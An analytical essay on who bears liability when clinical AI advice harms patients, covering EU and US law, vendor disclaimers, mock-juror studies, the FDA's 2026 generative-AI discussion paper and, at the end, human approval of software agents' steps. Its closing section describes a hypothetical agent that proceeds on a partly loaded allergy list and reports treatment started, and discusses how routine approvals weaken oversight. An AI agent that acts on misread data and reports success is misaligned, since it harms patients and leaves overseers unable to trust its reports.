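The first patient has a strong claim against the maker in the EU. People can expect medical software to check an allergy list it has already read, and neither the label nor the doctor's oversight removes the defect. In the US, the patient can plead negligence and describe the fault as a missing check, which fits both Hand's formula and Conway's distinction between an app's design and its ideas. No FDA approval blocks the claim. The maker could still argue that the doctor's mistake was the real cause, and in many states a jury could divide responsibility between the maker and the doctor.

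The second patient has a harder case to prove. A program can sometimes be wrong without being defective, and a careful doctor might have chosen the same drug. She also has to show that a different antibiotic would probably have worked, which is difficult because many patients with pneumonia get worse despite good treatment. Her case would be much stronger if the hospital had published its resistance data months earlier and the maker hadn't used it. But she would need to know that a program was involved before she could ask for its records.

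Liability therefore gives makers more reason to fix conspicuous faults, which doctors are more likely to catch anyway, than to fix the plausible mistakes that doctors tend to follow. A maker that responded only to the threat of lawsuits might add an excellent allergy check but leave its resistance data out of date.

The maker's argument that it only gave advice also depends on how the program acts. If a doctor has to approve each order by clicking a button, the maker can still point to that click, although a court may ask what the screen showed and how much time the doctor had. If the program places orders alone, no doctor decides whether to follow the recommendation. The maker could then hardly say that it had supplied only information, and a patient's claim would look much more like one over a faulty infusion pump.

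## How the advisory role passes risk to users

Suppose the antibiotic program recommends a dose that is too high for a patient with weak kidneys. The doctor accepts it, the patient permanently loses her hearing, and her care and lost earnings come to $400,000. She can sue the maker for negligence or under product liability law, but the arrangements around advisory software tend to move the cost to the doctor and the hospital. If nobody is liable, she bears the cost herself.

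Courts have decided few cases like this. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, including software outside medicine. Contract terms and official guidance are documented, but their effect in court is still mostly a prediction.

### The doctor's standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor. In England, doctors aren't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did and that opinion is logically defensible (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). A software recommendation doesn't lower this standard. If a drug's label calls for a smaller dose in patients with weak kidneys, the doctor should still know that or look it up.

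One doctor in the interview study *It's still 100% on me* (2026) had testified in a malpractice case about a physician who consulted a colleague and then departed from professional guidelines. The patient was harmed, and the physician was liable. The doctor expected the law to treat advice from software the same way.

Hospitals often pay for their employees' negligence, even if the hospital did nothing wrong. But the patient usually has to prove the employee's fault first, so the doctor can be found negligent even when the hospital pays the $400,000.

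### A warning to the doctor

In US law, the maker of a prescription drug or device usually has to warn the doctor, not the patient, about its risks. This is the learned intermediary doctrine, named after a phrase in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966). The idea is that the doctor understands the product, knows the patient and can weigh the risks for her. An adequate warning to the doctor can therefore defeat the patient's claim that the maker failed to warn her. Sterling Drug lost that case because it hadn't adequately warned doctors that its drug could damage eyesight.

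If the antibiotic program's maker clearly warned doctors that the program doesn't adjust doses for weak kidneys, the doctrine could shift much of the risk to the doctor. A general notice that the software "may contain errors" would be a much weaker defence, because it gives the doctor nothing specific to check. The doctrine also covers only failure to warn, so the patient could still argue that the program's design is defective because it ignores kidney results. It is unclear whether the doctrine applies to exempt decision support, since no doctor prescribes it and it isn't a device.

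### What vendors put in their contracts

OpenEvidence offers an AI tool that answers clinicians' medical questions. Under its *Network Terms of Use* (2025), users are "solely responsible" for evaluating its information and for how they use it in treatment decisions. The company excludes liability for injury and death and caps its total liability at $100. Users must also indemnify the company by covering claims and legal costs that arise from their use of the service.

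The injured patient never agreed to these terms, so the cap doesn't by itself limit what she can recover. The indemnity could matter more, because if she won $400,000 from a company with this clause, the company could ask the doctor to repay it. A court might refuse to enforce the indemnity against an individual doctor, and OpenEvidence limits its liability only as far as the law allows.

Other vendors use similar wording. AgileMD's *Terms of Service* exclude liability to the customer "or any other person" for losses from the software's output. PrescriberPoint's *AI Terms of Use Rider* goes further and forbids clinicians to use the company's AI service for clinical decision support, although the company offers it to them as professionals. Lawyers who advise hospitals describe the same pattern. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* notes that vendors typically present themselves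 as "only a tool", and ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* lists the limits vendors usually place on their liability, such as promising to cover only losses from intended uses.

Some disclaimers conflict with the product's purpose. *How AI should be used in radiology* examined the intended-use statements of 139 commercial AI products. Of these, 56 contained disclaimers, and 13 of the disclaimers contradicted the maker's own claims, for example by ruling out diagnostic use of a product meant to aid diagnosis.

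A contract can defeat a patient's claim even if the patient never signed it. In *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), heart-screening software classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. Mello and Guha report that the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licence gave physicians the final decision. The claim that the physicians should have questioned the result could go to trial.

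This is the clearest example of an advice label protecting a maker in court, but other courts have allowed claims against developers. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.

### Professional guidance and insurance

Official guidance often makes the clinician responsible for the final decision. NHS England has done this for AI in English hospitals, and Japan's health ministry treated AI as a "tool" in a 2018 notice that left final responsibility for diagnosis with the physician (*Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*). A court may use such guidance as evidence of what a reasonable doctor would do, though the guidance does not itself settle liability.

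Some guidance also tells hospitals to examine vendors' disclaimers. Ontario's guidance on AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations, urges caution if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", because health care is usually high-risk (*Regulating the drafting fiction*).

Insurance premiums spread the cost across the profession, so few doctors would pay the $400,000 themselves. But the doctor still has to defend the case, and US insurers must report malpractice payments for individual doctors to a federal database that hospitals check. Policies often exclude liability that a doctor takes on only by contract, such as a promise to indemnify a vendor. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* advises clinicians to check their cover for relevant exclusions.

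### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, a part that draws heat away from the rest of a machine. Their argument has five steps:

1. In the usual design, software turns a patient's electronic data into a recommendation, which the clinician accepts or replaces.
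2. The clinician has little control over how the software works and can't fully understand it. A doctor may not know, for example, that a diabetes program is less accurate for some ethnic groups.
3. Official guidance still gives the clinician the final decision and may hold the clinician legally accountable for it.
4. Patients find it easier to sue the clinician and the hospital than the developer. They don't have to prove a defect in complex software, and the hospital can afford to pay.
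5. The clinician can't easily recover the money from the developer, because that requires proof that the developer is liable too, and the contract may rule it out.

The clinician is therefore liable for mistakes that others had more power to prevent. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to respond by switching the software off.

The guidance and the contract terms in this argument are well documented. The fourth step depends on the country. Lawton and colleagues wrote about England and Wales, where software supplied without hardware appeared to fall outside product liability law. The EU's new directive covers such software and makes defects easier to prove, so suing the maker should become more attractive there. The second step depends on the kind of mistake. A doctor can check a kidney dose in a minute, but can't inspect the maker's training data.

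In a later project, clinicians and actors playing patients took part in simulated consultations with AI. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) report universal agreement that the clinician would be liable if something went wrong. This is good evidence of what clinicians fear, but they could be wrong about the law.

Madeleine Clare Elish described a similar pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, Elish argued, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

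Elish wrote mainly about blame, and Lawton and colleagues mainly about legal liability. A legislature can move liability to the software's maker, but a doctor's colleagues may still blame the doctor for clicking the button.

### Must doctors defer to better software?

Doctors can seem to face a bad outcome whether they follow an AI tool's advice or reject it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who thinks a thyroid nodule is harmless when an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the AI's assessment could lead to a needless biopsy, while rejecting it exposes the doctor to a claim if the AI turns out to be right.

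Berz argues that English law gives doctors more discretion than this. They aren't automatically negligent for disagreeing with software that is more accurate on average, because the software may be less accurate than a particular doctor or work less well for a particular patient. A doctor could have a duty to follow the software only if its use was lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand the reasons for its output in clinical terms. Even then, the doctor could depart from it for a good reason.

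Following endorsed software within its intended use would also normally count as reasonable, unless other evidence suggested otherwise. This weakens the claim that clinicians will bear every loss. But the protection depends on endorsement and explanations, which many advisory programs lack. Berz also thinks doctors should record how they weighed the software's output, since a court may draw conclusions against someone who failed to keep required records.

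A patient can't win a malpractice claim if the doctor acted reasonably, and may also be unable to prove that the software was defective. Protecting the doctor would then leave the loss with the patient rather than move it to the software's maker.

The case for making doctors carry this risk is persuasive for the kidney dose. Hospitals pay doctors to exercise judgement, insurers spread the cost of their mistakes, and liability gives them a reason to read a recommendation before they accept it. The case is less persuasive for a hidden fault in the model, because pay and insurance do not give doctors access to the maker's tests or more time with each patient.

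### What mock jurors decide

Researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented malpractice cases, since real ones are rare and often settle. Two related studies used cases in which a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The first had more than 1,300 participants (Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The second had 282 (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026).

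| What happened | Against the radiologist | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI | Nearly 75% | Penn State |
| AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan before and after the AI | 53% | Penn State |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% | Brown University |
| No AI | Over 56% | Brown University |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% | Brown University |
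| AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% | Brown University |

When the AI and the radiologist were both wrong, jurors judged the radiologist no more harshly than when there was no AI. They were harsher when the radiologist had disagreed with an AI that was right. The figures can't show how jurors would divide blame between the radiologist and the AI's maker, because the jurors judged only the radiologist.

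Suppose jurors treated the antibiotic program the same way, and a wrong drug did equal harm whether the doctor or the program chose it. Let *p* be the chance that the program is wrong. A doctor who follows it loses a lawsuit with probability 0.5 × *p*, and one who rejects it loses with probability 0.75 × (1 − *p*). A doctor who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would reject the program when *p* was above 60 per cent, while one who cared only about the patient would reject it when *p* was above 50 per cent. Fear of lawsuits could therefore raise *a*, the share of wrong recommendations that doctors follow.

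Reading the scan twice reduced the penalty but takes more of the radiologist's time. It is unknown whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested a different case, in which a cancer patient was harmed after receiving either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. US adults rated how reasonable the doctor had been on a seven-point scale. When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted it scored 5.45 and those who rejected it scored 4.74. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, the scores were nearly equal, at 5.16 and 5.03.

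German physicians also rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. Their ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. An earlier US experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, likewise found that accepting AI advice reduced judged liability. This evidence comes from only a few invented cases, but it suggests that doctors face a greater risk of liability when they overrule software than when they follow it.

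### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply

If a software maker can prevent a mistake for less than users can, but users pay for the harm, nobody may have a good reason to prevent it. Suppose 100 hospitals use the antibiotic program, and its kidney fault causes $20,000 of harm a year at each, or $2 million in total. The maker could fix the fault for $300,000 a year. A hospital could catch the wrong doses by paying a pharmacist $30,000 a year to recheck them.

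If the hospitals pay for the harm, none will spend $30,000 to avoid a $20,000 loss. The maker saves $300,000 by not fixing the fault, and patients suffer $2 million of harm. If the maker had to pay for that harm, it would fix the fault.

The hospitals could solve this themselves by each paying the maker $3,000 for the fix. But they would have to know about the fault and agree to act together, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. They could also stop buying the program. In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) mathematically modelled a case where physicians are liable if an algorithm that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group leads them to the wrong treatment. As liability rises, physicians at first use the AI less for those patients. When liability rises further, the maker invests in accuracy and use recovers. The model covers discrimination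 rather than malpractice, but it illustrates how liability on users can eventually put pressure on makers, although some patients may be worse off in the meantime.

A maker can have reason to fix a fault even if it bears only part of the loss. In the example, any share above 15 per cent of the $2 million justifies the $300,000 fix. But if only one injured patient in ten wins compensation, a maker that pays every successful claim expects to lose $200,000, so it still wouldn't fix the fault. Opaque software makes this problem worse. Mello points out in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) that a bad model nobody can explain may attract fewer lawsuits than a better, easily understood one, because lawyers can't prove that the unexplained model caused the harm.

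### Sharing the loss

Hospitals can share liability with developers by contract. Mello and Guha suggest that developers pay for errors in the output and hospitals for misuse or poor deployment. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) advises buyers to ask for robust indemnities. Mello and Guha think hospitals can get such terms because many developers are competing for their business, but a small clinic that accepts standard terms online has little chance to negotiate. Indemnities would probably raise the price of the software, and the parties could still argue over whether accepting a wrong dose counts as an error or as misuse. A promise to pay is also worth little if the developer goes bankrupt, so contracts may need to require insurance.

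*Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* proposes joint liability for clinicians and hospitals as an interim step. This would spare individual doctors some of the burden and simplify claims, but it wouldn't give the maker a reason to fix the kidney fault.

Lawmakers could instead limit disclaimers. The EU's new directive already stops makers from excluding liability to injured people, but a maker that compensates them could still use an indemnity to recover the money from a hospital. A stronger rule would also bar indemnities for defects in the maker's own product. Makers might respond by raising prices or withdrawing cheap tools, some of which may do more good than harm.

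A no-fault fund would compensate patients without requiring them to prove who was careless. Berz sees a possible role for such funds where opaque software makes it impracticable to establish who is responsible. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* recommends that the clinician have day-to-day responsibility, the vendor take over when someone demonstrates a defect in the design or in an update, and a no-fault pool cover the rest.

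A compensation fund would help the patient who can't prove anyone's fault, but someone has to finance it, and more people would probably claim. It could also weaken makers' incentive to prevent harm. If every maker paid the same fee, the maker of the antibiotic program would save nothing by fixing its kidney fault. Fees based on each product's record of harm would restore that incentive, but the fund's administrators would first need to establish which injuries the software had caused.

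## Chatbots that say they do not give medical advice

A patient who asks a chatbot which antibiotic to take for a cough and fever has nobody else to check the answer first. When a doctor follows bad advice from software, by contrast, the doctor, the hospital and the vendor can dispute which of them should have caught the mistake.

US law appears to treat advice to patients as riskier than advice to professionals. The exemption for decision support covers only recommendations to health care professionals, so software that recommends treatments to patients is normally a medical device. Yet general chatbots such as ChatGPT answer patients' questions without FDA clearance, and the trade news site MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as outside the agency's purview.

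### What makes a chatbot a device

The explanation is that the law classifies software by its intended use. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's (2025) summary of the statute, AI is a device if its maker intends it to be used to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. The ability to do these things does not alone make software a device. Similarly, a kitchen knife sold for cutting vegetables is not a medical device, even though it can open an abscess.

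A company that advertised an app for choosing your own antibiotic would therefore need the FDA's authorisation. A general chatbot could give the same answer as the app without authorisation, because its maker offers it for homework, cooking, programming and anything else people ask about. This is odd, since the company with the narrow app has probably tested that task much more thoroughly. But a rule based only on what software can do would be impractical, because it would make every search engine a medical device.

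A disclaimer such as "this is not medical advice" is evidence of the maker's intentions, supplied by the maker itself. A maker can go further and forbid medical uses in its terms of use, as PrescriberPoint does by barring clinicians from using its AI service for clinical decisions. A company gives up little by imposing such a ban if its software still answers medical questions.

Regulators don't have to accept a company's statement that its chatbot does not give medical advice. US regulations define a product's intended use by the maker's "objective intent", which regulators can infer from the product's label, advertisements, design and the circumstances of its distribution. Suppose a chatbot company's terms rule out medical use, but the company adds a button for uploading blood test results and runs an advertisement in which a parent asks about a child's fever. The FDA could reasonably conclude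 that the company intends a medical use. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the health care law firm Hall Render, advises companies to consider the outputs their product realistically gives and how people use it, as well as their own claims.

The consequences are less clear if a company merely knows that people ask its chatbot about their health, as it surely does. MedTech Dive reports a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use large language models had used one for mental health. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. That claim would be strong evidence of a medical purpose if a company printed it in a brochure, but when a model generates it during a conversation, the company can answer that it never meant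 to say so.

### Wellness, or something close to it

The Cures Act also excluded software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle from device law, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA has a separate policy for low-risk wellness products, which it revised in January 2026. A promise to help people sleep better concerns wellness, unlike a promise to treat insomnia, which is a disease.

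Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the FDA has loosened some restrictions on which digital tools can count as wellness products, but hasn't changed how it regulates software that is a device. The diabetes company Dexcom had already added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024. The feature analyses a user's readings and gives personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it didn't have to submit the feature to the FDA before sale.

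Friedman describes most generative AI tools now on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies build tools for administrative tasks or for following up on established guidelines, and wait for someone else to find out what the FDA will require of a regulated product.

The wellness boundary works tolerably well for a product that does one thing, but poorly for a chatbot, because the user can change the subject. Someone may ask how to sleep better and, ten minutes later, whether to double a dose of sleeping pills. The American Medical Association has told members of Congress that current rules weren't designed for tools that can move from casual conversation to therapeutic guidance within a single interaction. It wants lawmakers to make the FDA clarify which AI tools count as wellness products and which need review, Healthcare Dive reports.

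### The patient as the reviewer

The case for regulating advice lightly depends on the user being a trained person who knows things the software doesn't. Patients know some things that no record contains, such as how they feel today, but most can't tell whether an antibiotic suits their infection. So *a*, the share of wrong recommendations that the user follows, is probably higher for patients than for doctors.

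A chatbot also depends on patients to supply the facts. The antibiotic program in a hospital reads the patient's record, including the allergy list, whereas a chatbot may have only what the user thinks to type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers correctly 95 per cent of the time when it has all the facts, but 50 per cent of the time when an important one is missing. If users leave out an important fact in a fifth of conversations, it will be right in only 86 per cent of them. A company that tests its model on complete written cases would report 95 per cent.

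Many people who ask a chatbot for medical advice might otherwise ask nobody. A person with a fever on a Sunday night may have no doctor to call, and a fairly good answer could get them to hospital in time. This is a serious argument for letting chatbots answer, but it doesn't justify leaving the answers untested.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the fullest account so far of how it might judge such answers. It is a discussion paper, neither guidance nor policy. The FDA says the paper proposes no policy changes, and it leaves open whether the ideas fit the agency's current legal powers or would need new ones.

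Formal rules may be years away. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not issue the main guidance until years later.

Covington also points out that the FDA doesn't explain when generative AI software counts as a device. The paper covers only products that already do. This is the most important detail for a general chatbot. The FDA is prepared to discount a disclaimer when judging a device's risk, but a company may already have used the same disclaimer to argue that its chatbot isn't a device.

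Lawyers disagree slightly about how much that should reassure companies. Wilson Sonsini notes that the framework isn't designed to determine whether a product is a medical device, but thinks it probably shows where the FDA might limit enforcement discretion. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies that have classified their tools as outside the FDA's jurisdiction to reconsider, especially if patients use them.

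### Activity and consequence

The FDA's possible framework is a grid with two axes. The horizontal axis describes what the software does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring lists four positions:

- information that doesn't direct the user to act, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack
- information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
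- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The vertical axis shows how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin, ranks high, although the software only supplies information in both cases. Software that acts isn't always more dangerous than software that informs. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

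*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software becomes more independent, people have less chance to stop a mistake, so the probability of harm rises. The horizontal axis is a rough substitute for *a*.

Whether software tells the user what to do is only a rough guide to whether the user will catch its mistakes. A program that measures something from a signal may not recommend any action, but the user can't check the number and will probably believe it. The FDA is considering placing such functions higher on the consequence axis, and may do the same for functions that patients use. The extra scrutiny seems right, but consequence is the wrong axis to adjust. If the user can't spot a wrong insulin dose, the mistake is more likely to get through, but the dose does the same damage.

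### Three answers on the grid

The FDA sees directiveness as a continuum. An answer becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". The agency also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that directs action may not make it less directive.

The table applies this to three invented answers. It assumes that the chatbot is a device, which its maker might dispute.

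| Chatbot's answer | Activity | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctors usually treat bacterial pneumonia with antibiotics. The choice depends on age, allergies and how ill the patient is." | Information, non-directive | Fairly limited |
| "Hydrocortisone cream should calm your poison ivy rash." | Information, mildly action-directing | Limited |
| "At your age, the amoxicillin you have left over usually clears up a chest infection like this. Talk to your doctor." | Information, action-directing | Potentially severe |

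The third answer contains no instruction to take the drug, but it refers to the user's age, symptoms and the tablets in their cupboard, so anyone reading it will take it as a recommendation to use them. Following it could be very dangerous if the user is allergic to penicillin or has pneumonia that needs hospital treatment. The answer's last sentence does little to reduce this danger, because the user can take the tablets on Sunday and see the doctor on Thursday.

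A different warning, such as "Don't take those tablets until a doctor has examined you", could do some good. It tells the user what to avoid, so it would at least count as information for safety. A chatbot that asked about allergies before discussing any antibiotic would be safer still.

A conversation can move from the first answer in the table to the third by small steps, each of which looks reasonable after the last, so checking answers one at a time isn't enough. The FDA is therefore considering judging devices over realistic conversations. If each reply had a 2 per cent chance of turning information into an instruction, and the replies were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one such reply. In practice each reply builds on earlier ones, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

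The FDA also counts both missed cases and false alarms when software decides who needs care. A chatbot that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital will never miss a heart attack among them. But if 30 in 1,000 of these users are having a heart attack, it will also send the other 970, some of whom will learn to ignore it.

### Examining software like a doctor

The usual way to test medical software is to try a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the FDA's concern that the range of possible inputs and outputs for generative AI is too wide for this method to work.

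Doctors qualify without being tested on every possible patient, and the FDA is considering a competency-based approach loosely modelled on that process. The maker would first run the finished product, not just the model inside it, through benchmarks. Innolitics lists ten elements: three on safety, four on clinical proficiency, two on whether the abilities hold up across different conditions and groups of people, and one for agents. A device could fail on safety by being too reassuring, expressing false confidence about contested evidence, or giving in to emotional manipulation. It could also fail by refusing too much, so a company couldn't pass by making its chatbot decline every hard question.

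Clinical confirmation would come next. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour:

1. running the device on past patients' real inputs
2. running it in a live clinic with its outputs hidden from staff ("shadow deployment")
3. conversations with trained actors who play patients
4. having clinicians judge its work on real cases
5. a prospective clinical study, which not every device would need

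Shadow deployment is safe, but it cannot measure *a*, because nobody sees the advice. Conversations with actors would show how the software responds when a patient describes symptoms badly, though an actor with a script may not be confused in the way a frightened patient is. Finding out whether patients follow wrong advice requires watching real people use the software. The FDA moves some way towards this. Its communication benchmark includes automation bias, and Wilson Sonsini reports that the agency may sometimes treat the person and the AI together as the thing to test.

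The maker also needs something to compare the device with. The FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. It also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care people would get without the device, which might be none. The choice could determine whether a chatbot passes. A chatbot that is somewhat worse than a doctor could help a user who would otherwise see nobody but harm one who would otherwise see a doctor, and it may lack the information to distinguish between them.

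Lenz is less impressed by the new terms, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz sees a more basic gap in the FDA's guidance, which doesn't discuss how makers should specify what a device with variable outputs is supposed to do. Any pass mark has to come from that specification.

### Less proof before sale, more watching afterwards

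The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for signs of declining performance. Monitoring matters because a medical chatbot can change when the supplier of its underlying model updates that model. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models, and device makers could then refer to those files in their own applications.

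Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of people and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Innolitics is paid by companies that would save that money, but its point about versions is sound. Lenz doubts that the exchange will happen, because the FDA has offered something similar before and been reluctant to follow through.

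Monitoring a chatbot for patients is also harder than monitoring hospital software. The clinician who reviews a sample can see that the chatbot recommended leftover amoxicillin, but won't learn whether the user took it or what happened next unless someone contacts the user. A maker that wants to offer monitoring instead of proof should have to follow up with at least some of its users.

There are few precedents. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. Innolitics, however, cites a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two accounts may differ over what counts as a device that uses generative AI, because Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. The FDA has also let some generative AI products into a pilot programme that collects real-world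 data without requiring authorisation first. One of them, from Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

### What people told the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and developers of AI models, supports the two axes and agrees that "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an answer less directive. It complains that the FDA hasn't said what would. Two makers could therefore place similar products differently on the grid, and FDA reviewers would have no common standard for judging between them. The Chamber also fears that sharp boundaries would lead makers to design around them instead of reducing risk. That fear seems well founded, given how much already depends on whether software "informs" or "drives"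 a decision.

The Chamber is less convincing about patients. It wants the FDA to consider the path from the output to the clinical action, rather than presume that software is riskier because patients use it. It says that information for a patient to discuss at a future appointment is very different from a recommendation to change a drug dose at once. That is true if the patient waits for the appointment. But a maker can easily describe its chatbot as a way to prepare for appointments, and the FDA would then need evidence that people use it that way. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's concern here matches the exemption for decision support, which requires that users can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

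People outside the industry want the FDA to do more. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring but regards commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told the same outlet that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health.

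Abinader's proposal would change more than anything in the FDA's paper would, because companies could no longer avoid oversight by disclaiming a medical purpose. It would probably need a new law. Congress would have to find a test that covers a chatbot discussing leftover amoxicillin but not an encyclopedia describing the drug. A sensible place to start would be how specific and personal the answer is, which the FDA already proposes to consider for devices.

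Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has the authority to carry out even its own ideas. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports questions about the agency's power over devices that can do a doctor's work. US states license doctors, and an FDA examination for software that diagnoses and prescribes would be close to a licence.

The FDA asks separately about agents, which can carry out several steps and use other software. Some, such as those that coordinate care or write up notes, may not be medical devices. For those that are, the FDA asks how independence, access to tools and fewer chances for human review should affect what a maker has to prove. Its proposed benchmark would test whether an agent plans safely, detects tool failures, and stops for a person's approval before taking an irreversible action.

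## Software agents that recommend, ask for approval and act

If an agent stops for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible, how much safer that makes it depends on how often it stops and how carefully the person checks each time. Someone supervising an agent may have to make hundreds of these decisions in a day, whereas a doctor who receives one antibiotic recommendation has only one to make.

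*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. The same model that answers questions in a chatbot can become an agent when someone connects it to tools.

### Where a person can still decide

An agent plans, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step. It repeats this loop until it finishes or gets stuck, or until someone stops it. Suppose a hospital gives tools to the antibiotic program and asks it to start treating a patient's pneumonia.

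| Stage | What the program does | What a person could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Proposes an antibiotic and a repeat blood test | Whether the approach is right, before anything happens |
| Tool call | Requests the allergy list, and later prepares an order | Whether this one action should go ahead |
| Result | Receives an allergy list that loaded only in part | Whether the program has understood what came back |
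| Next step | Carries on as if the patient had no allergies | Whether to interrupt |
| Finish | Reports that treatment has started | Whether to undo it, if that is still possible |

People are least likely to be involved at the third stage. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, asked by default for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Under a similar rule in a hospital, the agent would ask the doctor to approve the order but not to check how it had read the allergy list. If it had misread the list, the doctor would see a sensible drug at a sensible dose and no sign of the mistake.

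### Twenty approvals

Suppose that an agent takes 20 steps, that each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and that the user approves 70 per cent of the wrong ones. For a single recommendation, the chance that a mistake gets through is 0.01 × 0.7, or 0.7 per cent. For the whole task it is much higher:

chance of at least one wrong action = 1 − (1 − 0.007)^20 ≈ 13%

If nobody reviewed the steps, the figure would be 18 per cent, so a reviewer who catches three mistakes in ten helps only a little.

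The formula assumes that the steps are independent, so that a mistake at one step, and the user's response to it, do not affect the others. Real agents break this assumption because each step builds on the last. With the same rates per step, the true figure could range from 0.7 per cent, if all 20 steps go wrong together and the user approves all of them or none, to 14 per cent, if no two wrong actions ever get through in the same 20 steps.

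The average number of wrong actions per task is 0.14 in every case, so when mistakes cluster, fewer tasks go wrong but each affected task contains more of them. For example, one misread allergy list could lead to a wrong drug, a wrong message to the pharmacy and a wrong note for the next doctor.

### Approval becomes routine

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of its plans. Plans come up less often and are easier to judge as a whole, though users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

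Like the rate at which lenders follow low credit scores, the 97 per cent approval rate isn't enough to determine *a*, here the share of wrong actions that people approve. If only 1 prompt in 100 were dangerous, users could reject every dangerous one and still approve 97 per cent of all prompts.

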